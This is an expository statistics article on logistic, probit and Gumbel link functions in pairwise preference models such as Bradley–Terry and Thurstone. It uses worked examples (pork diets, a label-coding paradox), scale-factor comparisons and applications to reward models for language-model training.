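# Logistic, probit and Gumbel link functions in pairwise preference models

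## How a preference model turns score differences into probabilities

A pairwise preference model is a statistical model of choices between two options at a time. Statisticians use such models for qualities that have no natural measuring scale, such as the taste of a dish, the strength of a chess player or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. Most people can say which of two answers they like better, but few can give either one an exact rating such as 7.3. The model uses many such choices to estimate a *score* for each option, a number that is higher the more a judge (or a pool of judges) favours it.

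The *preference probability* p is the probability that a judge chooses one option over another in a single comparison. The *link function* F is the curve that turns the difference between two scores into that probability. For options A and B with scores s_A and s_B,

p(A over B) = F(s_A − s_B).

Many statistics texts use "link function" for the inverse of this curve, which maps the probability back to the score difference. The two most common choices of F in practice are the logistic curve, F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model, and the normal distribution function, Φ(d), which gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, also known as the probit model. Both curves are S-shaped and equal one half at d = 0, and after rescaling they are hard to tell apart on a plot.

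### A small example: three diets, two judges

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes a 1952 experiment in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three different diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times. Judge 2 preferred diet 1 in seven of its ten comparisons, diet 2 in five and diet 3 in three. The fitted Bradley–Terry model gives the diets strengths of 0.532, 0.299 and 0.168, and the natural logarithms of these strengths are the scores. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set diet 3's score to zero, which makes diet 2's score 0.58 and diet 1's 1.15.

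The logistic link F then converts the score differences into probabilities. Diet 1 scores 0.58 higher than diet 2, and F(0.58) is about 0.64, so the model gives Judge 2 a 64% probability of choosing diet 1 over diet 2. Diet 2 scores higher than diet 3 by the same margin, so the probability of choosing diet 2 over diet 3 is also 64%. Diet 1 scores 1.15 higher than diet 3, which gives a 76% probability of choosing diet 1.

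The third figure follows from the other two, but the calculation depends on the link. Under the probit link, a preference probability of 64% corresponds to a score difference of 0.36. Two such steps make 0.72, and Φ(0.72) is also about 76%. The probabilities under the two links differ by less than half a percentage point, although diet 1 scores 1.15 under the logistic link and 0.72 under the probit link.

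Some restrictions apply with any link function. The main one is strong stochastic transitivity, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. No model of this kind fits a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and some statisticians doubt that the condition holds in every real application.

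### Score plus noise

Why should a judge with fixed tastes choose diet 1 only 64% of the time? The usual answer is *random utility*. On each occasion the judge's impression of an option equals its score plus a random error, and the judge picks the option with the larger total. The judge therefore chooses A over B when

s_A + e_A > s_B + e_B, or equivalently e_B − e_A < s_A − s_B.

The model assumes that a person prefers the item whose score plus random error is higher. The probability of preferring the first item is F, the distribution function of the error difference, evaluated at the score difference. Normal errors give the probit link, and independent Gumbel errors give the logistic link. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) derives both as random-utility models for the preferences of language-model users.

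If the two errors are independent and have the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing, so their difference is symmetric around zero. That yields the identity

F(d) + F(−d) = 1.

Without ties, the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A must add up to one. The identity F(−x) = 1 − F(x) guarantees this for any score difference x. It also forces F(0) = 1/2, so two options with equal scores are equally likely to win.

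### Where the two models came from

The probit version came from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone supposed that a handwriting specimen or a lifted weight makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. He defined the psychological scale as the spacing of specimens that makes these impressions normally distributed, rather than assuming that they were, and called the scale "at best an artificial construct". The simplest of his five cases, Case V, gives every specimen the same spread of impressions and no correlation between them. The score difference is then √2 Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function and p is the observed proportion. The factor is √2 because the difference of two independent errors with equal variance has twice the variance of either one. Frederick Mosteller worked out the statistics of Case V in 1951, so it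 is also called the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

The logistic version came from chess. In a paper dated 1928 or 1929, depending on the scholar, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave each player a strength u and set the probability that player r beats player s at u_r/(u_r + u_s). If each strength is written as e raised to a score, this probability is the logistic function of the score difference. Zermelo tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, there was then little work in the field for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo.

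Nobody has found much in ordinary data to favour one model over the other. Bradley compared the choice to the one between logits and probits in biological assay, and chose the logistic version because it had more extensions. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) also reports that the fitted models are usually very similar.

### Where people use them now

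Hamilton and colleagues list uses of the Bradley–Terry model in journal citations, college sports, animal behaviour, wine tasting and educational assessment. The Elo ratings of international chess are also based on the model but use a different unit, so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a probability of about 91%.

The largest new use of preference models is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that accounts for their choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the Bradley–Terry version the most common type. Developers build it by adding a small output layer to a language model, so that it produces one number per answer, and training it to minimize −ln F(s_chosen − s_rejected) with the logistic F. This loss is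 small when the model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one. Developers then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, which makes the score a target to maximize as well as a way to predict choices.

The probit link is more common in research on the preferences of language models themselves. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits a Thurstonian model to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. This is more general than Case V because the probability depends on the two variances as well as the difference in means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses the same framework, and each of its 28 fits correctly predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. This accuracy supports the order of the scores but is much weaker evidence about their spacing, since a model can predict every winner correctly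 and still get the differences between scores wrong.

### What comparisons cannot fix: the zero and the unit

Adding 5 to every score leaves every difference unchanged, so no set of comparisons can locate the zero. Analysts choose it by convention, either by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one option to zero. An option set to zero is called a *baseline*, and each person's scores are measured against it. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives an example in which students compared six European universities in pairs. With Stockholm at zero, the probit model gives London a score of 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so it predicts that Φ(0.421), or 66%, of students prefer London to Paris. We can't infer from these scores whether the students like any of the universities. As Cattelan points out, two people can make exactly the same choices while one likes every option and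 the other dislikes them all.

The same problem arises when comparing scores from separate data sets. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry ratings separately for each evaluator and set of contestants, setting one reference rating to zero each time, and warns that ratings from different fits "cannot simply be subtracted".

A less obvious problem is that the unit of the scores depends on the judge's noise. Under the logistic link, doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every score difference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that simulated judges who label a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time if their noise doubled. An observed 75% might therefore come from a modest score difference and a steady judge, or from twice the difference and a judge who is twice as noisy.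 *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows formally that when a judge's attention (in effect, the inverse of the noise) is unknown, comparisons reveal only the product of attention and score difference.

So the analyst assumes a noise size. In the logistic model, analysts usually set the scale parameter to 1, though Bierlaire points out in *Note on the scale parameter* that the parameter still exists even though it cannot be estimated. In the probit model, the analyst can use as the unit either the spread of a single option's error, as Thurstone did, or the spread of the difference between two errors, which removes the factor of 1.4142. The standard logistic and probit units also differ by a factor between 1.6 and 1.81, depending on how one matches the curves. The choice of unit does not affect a single judge's ranking, because changing it multiplies all of that judge's scores by the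 same positive number.

### Combining the scores of several people

With several people the conventions start to bite. Write s_k(x) for person k's score for outcome x, measured from a baseline. Three ways of ranking outcomes recur in the literature:

- The sum ranks outcomes by Σ s_k(x), the total over all people.
- The sum after a concave transform ranks them by Σ g(s_k(x)), where g rises by smaller and smaller increments, so that a gain to someone badly off counts for more than an equal gain to someone well off.
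- The max-min rule ranks them by the lowest s_k(x), that is, by the score of the worst-off person or group.

All of these rules are in current use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) evaluates robot policies by the mean of users' utilities, by their geometric mean and by an egalitarian measure that focuses on the worst-served users. The geometric mean belongs with the concave transforms, since ranking by it is the same as ranking by the sum of logarithms. It needs positive scores, which a preference model does not supply without a suitable baseline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that pooling everyone's choices into one model still applies a rule, but implicitly. Pooling also does not reliably recover the sum. Brodkey and Tamez (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that when users differ,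 their aggregate choice probabilities need not identify their average utilities.

All of these rules need scores that are comparable between people, and the pork judges' scores show why. Judge 1 disliked diet 1, preferring it only once in ten comparisons, and was indifferent between the other two. With diet 3 as the baseline, Judge 1's logit scores for diets 1, 2 and 3 are −2.20, 0 and 0, and Judge 2's are 1.15, 0.58 and 0. Moving the baseline to diet 1 doesn't change either judge's predicted choices. The table shows how it affects the combined scores, with g(s) = −e^(−s) as the concave transform. With only fifteen comparisons per judge, the figures illustrate the arithmetic but don't support reliable conclusions about pork.

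| Rule | Diets 1, 2, 3 with diet 3 as baseline | Diets 1, 2, 3 with diet 1 as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1.05, 0.58, 0: diet 2 first | 0, 1.62, 1.05: diet 2 first |
| Sum of −e^(−s) | −9.32, −1.56, −2.00: diet 2 first, diet 1 last | −2.00, −1.89, −3.27: diet 2 first, diet 3 last |
| Max-min | −2.20, 0, 0: diets 2 and 3 tie for first | 0, −0.58, −1.15: diet 1 first |

Shifting one person's zero adds the same constant to every outcome's total, so the ranking by sum stays the same. Under the concave rule, the outcomes in second and last place swap. Under max-min, diet 1 moves from last to first, even though the choice of zero is only a bookkeeping decision.

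Summing the scores has a weakness too, because it assumes that all judges' scores are in the same unit. If Judge 2's impressions fluctuate four times as much as Judge 1's, Judge 2's underlying differences must be four times as large as the table assumes to produce the same choices. With diet 3 as the baseline, the totals for diets 1, 2 and 3 then become 2.41, 2.30 and 0, and diet 1 wins. Researchers can estimate relative noise only when all judges are trying to perceive the same thing, because judges who want different things have no common scores to calibrate against. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares logistic and probit models for the case where judges do share a target, with a consistency parameter for each annotator and one set of scores for everybody.

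A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is often used to justify adding utilities across people. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates it, if individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever the individuals are, then social welfare must be a sum of individual utilities. The utilities in that theorem come from choices among gambles, so the size of a difference is measured by the risks a person will take for it. A preference model instead measures differences by how consistently someone chooses. The theorem does not show that the two measures agree, though work on language models often tacitly assumes that they do.

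Even if everyone accepts a baseline and a common noise size, someone still has to choose the shape of the noise. For one person and one pair of options, that choice cannot change which option is ahead, because any such link gives a probability above one half exactly when the score difference is positive. But sums and concave transforms use the sizes of the differences, and max-min compares one person's size with another's. The logistic and probit links assign different sizes to the same probabilities, especially when a preference is nearly certain, so the choice of link might change which outcome ranks first.

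## The two meanings of "Gumbel"

"Gumbel" refers to two different models, though some lists of link functions put it next to "logistic" and "probit" as if it were a third choice of the same kind. With *Gumbel noise*, each option's score has a random error with a Gumbel distribution, and the result is the ordinary logistic link. With the *Gumbel-curve link*, the analyst applies the Gumbel distribution function directly to the score difference. That curve is asymmetric, so in most paired comparisons it gives contradictory probabilities when someone swaps the labels of the two options.

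The distribution takes its name from Emil Gumbel, a mathematician who studied extremes such as the highest level a river reaches in a year. Its distribution function is

G(x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

The standard Gumbel distribution for maxima has a long tail on the right and almost none on the left. About 5% of draws are above 3, and about two in a billion are below −3.

### From Gumbel noise to the logistic link

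In the random-utility model, the judge chooses A when e_B < e_A + d, where d = s_A − s_B is the score difference. Suppose the two errors are independent and both have the distribution G.

1. Hold A's error at some value a. B's error is then below a + d with probability G(a + d), which equals exp(−e^(−d) · e^(−a)).
2. A's error varies, so average this probability over a, using the Gumbel density e^(−a) · exp(−e^(−a)). The chance of choosing A is ∫ exp(−e^(−d) · e^(−a)) · e^(−a) · exp(−e^(−a)) da, taken over all real a.
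3. Substitute t = e^(−a), which runs over the positive numbers and absorbs the factor e^(−a). The integral becomes ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

If the two items' scores have independent Gumbel errors with the same distribution, the difference between the errors follows a logistic distribution. This gives the logistic link, so for pairs the model is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. Each error is skewed, but their difference is symmetric because the two skews cancel.

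Work on reward models often starts from this description. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), for example, gives every annotator a hidden utility for each response and adds Gumbel noise with scale τ. The preference probability is then the logistic function of the utility difference divided by τ.

The derivation requires both errors to have the same scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the scale vary from prompt to prompt, but the two answers to any one prompt share it, so the link is still logistic. If A's errors had twice the scale of B's, the link would no longer be logistic. Gumbel errors are positive on average, so the larger scale would raise A's average error, and A would win about 55% of the time when both had the same score.

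### Working backwards from choices to noise

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that a logistic link does not imply Gumbel noise when people choose only between pairs. The pair probabilities depend on the distribution of the difference between two errors, and different error distributions can produce the same distribution of differences. In 1964, the mathematician R. G. Laha constructed a non-Gumbel distribution whose differences are exactly logistic. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott did not think anyone would want to base a theory of choice on it.

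The normal model is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, both variables must be normal, and the same holds for differences. So if pair probabilities followed the probit link exactly, and the errors were independent and had the same distribution, the errors would have to be normal. Without independence, nobody could recover the noise distribution from choices, because adding the same random amount to every option's total changes the errors but not which total is larger.

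Choices among three options carry more information than choices between two. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. This is *Luce's choice axiom*, and it is equivalent to giving each option a positive strength v and setting the probability of choosing option i to v_i divided by the total strength of the available options. For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the pork experiment, Judge 2's fitted strengths for the three diets are 0.532, 0.299 and 0.168, so if offered all three at once, the judge would pick them 53%, 30% and 17% of the time.

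Eric Holman and Anthony Marley showed that Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom for any number of options. Their proof amounts to comparing waiting times. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, so the option with the largest score plus error is the one with the shortest waiting time, where option i's waiting time has rate v_i = e^(s_i). The probability that option i has the shortest time is v_i divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula.

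Yellott then proved the converse, that among models that add independent, identically distributed errors to the scores, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy Luce's axiom when people choose among three options as well as two. Models that nearly agree on pairs can therefore differ on three options. For Judge 2, normal noise can reproduce the pair probabilities of 64%, 64% and 76% to within half a percentage point, but it gives probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15% for a choice among all three diets.

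However, Yellott (1978), in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, found pairs of noise distributions of different types that no experiment with three options can distinguish, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier paper. None of these pairs includes the Gumbel distribution, so the result about Luce's axiom still holds.

The asymmetry of Gumbel noise cancels out when a judge compares two options, but it affects the probabilities when a judge names the worst of three. Picking the smallest total is the same as reversing every sign and picking the largest, and a Gumbel error with its sign reversed is no longer Gumbel. Luce's axiom, applied to worst choices consistently with the pair probabilities, gives Judge 2 a 53% chance of naming diet 3 as the worst, while Gumbel noise gives 57%. Yellott used this sign reversal to explain Luce's puzzling theorem that no such noise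 model can satisfy the axiom for both best and worst choices unless all the options are equally likely.

### Coffee, tea and milk

Thurstone picked the normal distribution because it was familiar and gave scale values that agreed well with the data. Yellott looked for an assumption about choice that would have led to the Gumbel distribution instead. In his example, someone may take one drink from a tray that holds a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. It seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should stay the same if the tray instead holds k identical servings of each drink.

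In a random-utility model each cup has its own error, so what matters for coffee is its score plus the largest of k errors. For the chances to stay the same at every k, the largest of k errors must be distributed like a single error, apart from a shift that is the same for every drink. The Gumbel distribution has this property:

G(x)^k = exp(−k · e^(−x)) = G(x − ln k).

The left-hand side is the probability that all k errors are below x. The equation means that the largest of k Gumbel errors has the distribution of a Gumbel error shifted up by ln k. Coffee, tea and milk all shift by the same amount, so the differences between them keep the same distribution. Yellott proved that no other distribution has this property. With normal errors, the largest error varies less as k grows, so the scores matter more and the probability of choosing the favourite drink approaches 1.

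The argument's weak point is its assumption that each cup has an independent error. If identical cups of coffee make identical impressions, extra cups change nothing and any noise distribution passes the test. Independence also implies, oddly, that if three drinks are equally liked, adding a second identical cup of coffee raises the chance of choosing coffee from a third to a half. The argument is a good reason to consider the Gumbel distribution mathematically natural, but poor evidence about how people's impressions vary.

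W. A. Thompson and J. Singh had derived the two standard models in a different way in 1967. If a sensation is the sum of many independent signals, its error is roughly normal and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the largest of those signals, the Bradley–Terry model follows.

### The Gumbel-curve link

The Gumbel-curve link skips the errors on individual options and uses

F(d) = 1 − exp(−exp(d)).

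The score difference implied by a probability p is then ln(−ln(1 − p)), the complementary log-log of p. The curve is the distribution function of a negated Gumbel variable. Using G(d) itself gives the log-log link, which has the same problems in mirror image.

Outside paired comparisons, the curve has a sound justification. *Alternative Link Functions* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, derives it from counts. If the number of events follows a Poisson distribution with mean e^d, the chance of at least one event is 1 − exp(−e^d). An ecologist who records only whether a trap caught anything might use this curve. It need not be symmetric, because "nothing" and "at least one" are different kinds of outcome.

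A choice between A and B is different because the labels are arbitrary. Two identical options (d = 0) should each win half the time, but under this link A beats B with probability F(0) = 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. Swapping the labels gives B the same probability of beating A.

Shifting the curve sideways so that F(0) = 0.5 corrects the link only at d = 0. The shifted link is 1 − exp(−ln 2 · e^d), which gives a probability of 0.848 to an option one point ahead and 0.225 to an option one point behind. These are the two sides of a single contest, so they should sum to 1, but they sum to about 1.07. Changing the unit of d doesn't help, because the curve approaches one much faster than it approaches zero.

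Theoretical work on paired comparisons usually excludes such curves by assumption. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) calls a link valid only if F(t) = 1 − F(−t) for every t. *ROC Analysis for Paired Comparison Data* (2022) requires F to be the distribution function of a symmetric distribution.

### How the coding order can decide the winner

The contradiction can change a group decision. Suppose one person prefers A to B with probability 0.99, and two others each prefer B to A with probability 0.90. An analyst converts each probability to a complementary log-log score and adds the three scores. The analyst can code the responses as "A over B", so that a positive total favours A, or as "B over A", so that a positive total favours B.

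| | Coded "A over B" | Coded "B over A" |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | p = 0.99, score 1.527 | p = 0.01, score −4.600 |
| Person 2 | p = 0.10, score −2.250 | p = 0.90, score 0.834 |
| Person 3 | p = 0.10, score −2.250 | p = 0.90, score 0.834 |
| Sum | −2.97, so B wins | −2.93, so A wins |

The two columns contain the same preferences, but the transformation squeezes probabilities near one together and spreads out those near zero, so Person 1's near-certainty counts for 1.527 under one coding and 4.600 under the other. Using the shifted curve adds 0.367 to every score, which changes the totals to −1.87 and −1.83, and the winner still depends on the coding. The logit and probit sums for these three people also disagree with each other, but neither depends on the coding, because replacing p with 1 − p only changes the sign of each score.

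The lecture notes show the same sign change with data on beetles exposed to a poison. In a logistic regression, modelling survival instead of death reverses the signs of both coefficients but not their sizes. The intercept goes from −14.8 to 14.8, and the coefficient for concentration from 0.249 to −0.249. With the complementary log-log link, the same switch produces a different model. That may be acceptable for beetles, since death is a natural event to model. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (2012) argues that for ordered categories, whose direction is usually arbitrary, results should stay the same when the order is reversed. The same argument applies to a preference scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", because which end comes first is only a convention.

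### When asymmetry could be justified

An asymmetric model makes sense when the two positions in a comparison differ. For example, if a judge tastes one sample before the other, the analyst can code each trial by whether the judge chose the first sample. A's chance of beating B can then depend on which is tasted first.

Even then, the Gumbel curve is a strong and specific hypothesis about the order effect. With the unshifted curve, the first of two identical samples wins 63.2% of the time. If A is two points better than B, A wins 99.9% of the time when it comes first and 87.3% when it comes second. Evidence that tasters favour the first sample would not be enough to support this whole pattern.

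The usual solution is to keep a symmetric link and add a term for position. BradleyTerry2's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a widely available software package, uses

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s_i − s_j + δz,

where z is 1 if option i has the advantage and −1 if option j has it. In the guide's example of seven baseball teams, the estimated home advantage δ is 0.30. This multiplies the home team's odds by 1.35, so between two equal teams the home team wins about 57.5% of the time. The analyst estimates the size of the effect from the data, whereas the Gumbel curve would fix it in advance.

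An analyst who isn't interested in the order effect can often average it out. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) proves that, with a symmetric link, the best-fitting scores stay the same if the two presentation orders are averaged first. If A beats B 70% of the time when shown first and 60% when shown second, and both orders have equal weight in the data, the fit depends only on the average, 65%.

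Another common reason for choosing an asymmetric link is that one response is much more frequent than the other. Tasdan (2026), in *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions*, repeats this advice for binary data in general. In paired comparisons, though, the imbalance may come entirely from how the data were stored, in which case it has no bearing on the shape of the link. For example, the BradleyTerry2 guide analyses lizard fights from a file that lists the winner first, so the response is 1 in every row. Data for reward models have the same format, with a chosen answer and a rejected one.

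Specialised software reflects the symmetry requirement. The reference manual for BradleyTerry2 lists the logit, the probit and the cauchit, a symmetric link based on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, but not the complementary log-log. General regression software usually includes the complementary log-log. Since a paired-comparison model is an ordinary regression with a suitable table of predictors, an analyst can fit this Gumbel-curve link there without a warning. A simple check is to swap the two options in some rows, recode the responses to match, and refit the model. The scores stay the same if the link is symmetric.

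## Scale factors in the middle, divergence in the tails

A score difference of 1 means a preference probability of 73% under the logistic link and 84% under the probit link, so the two kinds of score are in different units. The usual remedy is to multiply every probit score by a constant, the *scale factor* k:

logit score ≈ k × probit score.

The two curves differ in shape as well as scale, so a constant k that matches one feature leaves the others unmatched. The published values of k differ because they were chosen to match different features.

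### Four features to match

Suppose we stretch the logistic curve to F(kz), where z is the probit score, and look for the k that makes it resemble Φ(z). The easiest feature to match is the slope at z = 0, where the judge has no preference. The slope of each curve at that point is the density of the error difference, which is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, for the normal distribution and 1/4 for the logistic. Stretching changes the logistic slope to k/4. Setting this equal to 1/√(2π) gives

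k = 4/√(2π) = 1.596.

*Binomial models*, an online textbook chapter, rounds the two densities to 0.4 and 0.25 as a rule of thumb for reading coefficients. Near an even split, adding 0.1 on the probit scale therefore raises the probability that an item is preferred by about 4 percentage points, and adding 0.1 on the logit scale raises it by about 2.5. The economist Takeshi Amemiya reached almost the same constant, 1.6, by trial and error in 1981. Amemiya compared the curves at 13 points, 11 of them between 0 and 1, which helps explain why the constant suits the middle.

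The match is worse further out. At a probit score of 1.75, the probit link gives 96.0%, while the logistic curve with k = 1.596 gives only 94.2%. A larger k narrows this gap by raising the logistic curve everywhere to the right of zero, but it also makes the curve too high closer to the middle. The maximum gap is smallest when these two gaps are equal, which happens at k = 1.702. Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, credits the derivation to a 1952 report by Haley. Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009), in *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution*, found the same value by numerical search, with a maximum gap of 0.0095 at z = 0.57, where the probit link gives 71.6% and the logistic curve 72.5%. The matching gap further out is near z = 2.04, where the probit link gives 98.0% and the logistic curve 97.0%.

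The constant became standard through item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models whether a person answers a test question correctly. The probability of a correct answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, much as a preference probability depends on the difference between two scores. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, put a factor D = 1.7 inside the logistic curve, citing Haley's result that Φ(x) and F(1.7x) differ by less than 0.01 for every x. This let test designers use the simpler logistic formula and still estimate abilities and difficulties on roughly the same scale as the normal model.

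Savalei (2006), in *Logistic Approximation to the Normal*, argued for a criterion based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood an analyst loses per observation by describing data from one distribution with another. If the noise is normal and the analyst describes it as logistic, the loss is smallest at k = 1.749. The divergence is not symmetric. If the noise is logistic and the analyst describes it as normal, the best constant is 1.814, because the best-fitting normal distribution always has the same mean and variance as the noise. Both calculations treat draws of the noise itself as the observations, but a comparison experiment records only choices, so the criterion is less directly relevant to preference models than its statistical basis suggests.

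Finally, one can match the standard deviations. The logistic distribution has variance π²/3, about 3.29, so

k = π/√3 = 1.814.

Scaling the logistic distribution to a standard deviation of 1 gives the easiest scale factor to derive but the worst match in the middle. Much of the distribution's variance comes from its long tails, so this scaling makes the centre too narrow, and the logistic curve is 14% steeper at zero than the probit curve.

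| Scale factor | What it matches | Preference probability above ½ at which it is exact | Largest gap between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.596 | Slope at zero | none | 0.018 |
| 1.702 | Smallest possible largest gap | 0.89 | 0.0095 |
| 1.749 | Kullback–Leibler divergence, normal noise | 0.93 | 0.015 |
| 1.814 | Standard deviation | 0.96 | 0.023 |

Comparing the densities rather than the curves gives other constants. Cook (2023), in *Logistic / Normal approximation*, minimized the distance between the two densities in several ways. Converted to the k used here, 1.63 minimizes the total absolute difference and 1.60 minimizes the largest difference. With k = 1.60 the densities differ by at most 0.018, compared with 0.055 when the standard deviations match. The contrast is milder for the curves. In an earlier post, Cook put their largest gap at about 0.017 for k = 1.6 and 0.022 for k = π/√3,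 and recommended 1.6 as a good compromise for both curves and densities.

For preference data, the appropriate scale factor depends on where most of the probabilities lie. Linacre (1997), in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, computed the exact ratio of logit to probit score at several points and found about 1.6 near an even split, 1.65 at 80% and 1.70 at 88%. Linacre concluded that 1.7 is too high for a test unless the average success rate exceeds 85%, and suggested about 1.63 (the square root of 2.65) for a common shortcut method of estimating test scores. An experiment in which most pairs split between 60/40 and 80/20 calls for a similar value. The well-known 1.702 minimizes the largest error over all possible probabilities, including those that an experiment may never produce.

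The constant is easy to apply in the wrong direction. One probit corresponds to about 1.7 logits, but Linacre's note gives the rule in brackets as one logit to 1.7 probits. For the same probability, the logit score is always the larger number, provided the probit unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two errors, as assumed so far.

### One option's noise or the difference between two

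The other common unit is Thurstone's, the standard deviation of one option's error, which makes every score √2 times as large (Tsukida and Gupta, *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, 2011).

For probit scores in Thurstone's unit, the scale factors are therefore the table's values divided by √2, which are 1.13, 1.20, 1.24 and 1.28.

The last of these figures can be derived directly from Gumbel noise. A standard Gumbel error has variance π²/6, or 1.645, so its standard deviation is 1.28. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for choice-modelling software, uses this comparison when it gives logit coefficients as √1.6 times those of a model whose errors have variance 1. For probit models, however, the same software sets the variance of the *difference* between two errors to 1, so anyone comparing its logit and probit coefficients by standard deviation should use 1.81, not 1.28.

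The 1.6 in that manual is also easy to misread. It is a variance (1.645, rounded down), and it is close to the slope-matching factor of 1.596 only by coincidence. Converting scores with the variance requires taking its square root first, whereas the slope factor can be used directly.

In the pork experiment, judge 2's 64% preference for diet 1 over diet 2 is a logit score of 0.58 and a probit score of 0.36, or 0.51 in Thurstone's unit. An analyst who mistakes the 0.51 in a published table for an ordinary probit score and multiplies it by 1.7 gets 0.86, which the logistic link converts to a preference probability of 70%. That error of six percentage points is more than six times the largest gap between the logistic and probit curves at k = 1.702. An analyst can avoid it by first checking what probability the source assigns to a score difference of 1. This is 84% if the unit is the standard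 deviation of the difference, 76% if it is the standard deviation of one option's error, and 73% if the scores are logits.

### The same probabilities on each scale

A table of scores avoids the need to choose a scaling constant, because the scales can be compared at the same preference probability. The last two columns are for the Gumbel link in its complementary log-log form, ln(−ln(1 − p)), which needs two columns because it is asymmetric.

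| p | Logit score | Probit score | Ratio | Gumbel-curve score at p | Gumbel-curve score at 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.253 | 1.60 | −0.087 | −0.672 |
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 0.674 | 1.63 | 0.327 | −1.246 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 1.282 | 1.71 | 0.834 | −2.250 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 2.326 | 1.98 | 1.527 | −4.600 |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | 3.090 | 2.24 | 1.933 | −6.907 |
| 0.9999 | 9.210 | 3.719 | 2.48 | 2.220 | −9.210 |

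Between preference probabilities of 60% and 90%, the ratio of the logit to the probit rises only from 1.60 to 1.71, so a constant of 1.65 would be accurate to within 4%. At 99% the ratio is above all the published constants, and it keeps rising as the probability approaches 100%.

The increments show the pattern more clearly than the ratios. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to the logit score, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.30. Each step makes the less favoured option ten times less likely to win, and a tenfold change in the odds always moves the logit score by ln 10. On the probit scale, the same two steps add 0.76 and 0.63.

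Tsukida and Gupta describe the same divergence on scales with matched standard deviations. The logistic model estimates slightly smaller score differences than the probit model for proportions near one half and slightly larger ones for proportions near 0 or 1, with the two crossing at about 96%. The gap is slight for most experiments, but at 99.99% the rescaled logit score is 5.08 and the probit score is 3.72.

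In the Gumbel-curve columns, when a preference is nearly certain, the score at 1 − p is almost exactly minus the logit score at p, and the score at p is almost exactly the natural logarithm of that logit score (ln 9.21 is 2.22). So the Gumbel link stretches the lower end of the scale as much as the logit does and compresses the upper end more than the probit does. The score at p = 0.6 is negative because this link's zero is at p = 0.632.

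### How quickly upsets become rare

The scales come apart because the links disagree about *upsets*, the comparisons in which the lower-scoring option wins. Under the logistic link, the chance of an upset at a score difference d is

1 − F(d) = 1/(1 + e^d) ≈ e^(−d) for large d.

Each extra point of score divides the chance by about 2.7, however large the lead already is.

For the normal distribution there is no exact formula, but a short argument gives a good approximation. The chance of an upset is the area under the normal density φ(t) beyond d. Everywhere in that region t/d is at least 1, so multiplying the density by t/d can only increase the area. The new area is easy to calculate, because the integral of t·φ(t) from d to infinity is φ(d). Hence

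1 − Φ(d) < φ(d)/d = e^(−d²/2)/(d√(2π)).

At d = 3 this bound is 0.00148 and the true value is 0.00135. Including the next term of the standard series for the normal tail (see MaRDI's database entry *DLMF:7.12#Ex2*) multiplies the bound by 1 − 1/d² and brings the approximation within 3% of the true value. Because the exponent is d²/2, each extra point of score counts for more than the previous one under the probit link. Raising d from 1 to 2 divides the chance of an upset by 7, from 2 to 3 by 17, and from 3 to 4 by 43.

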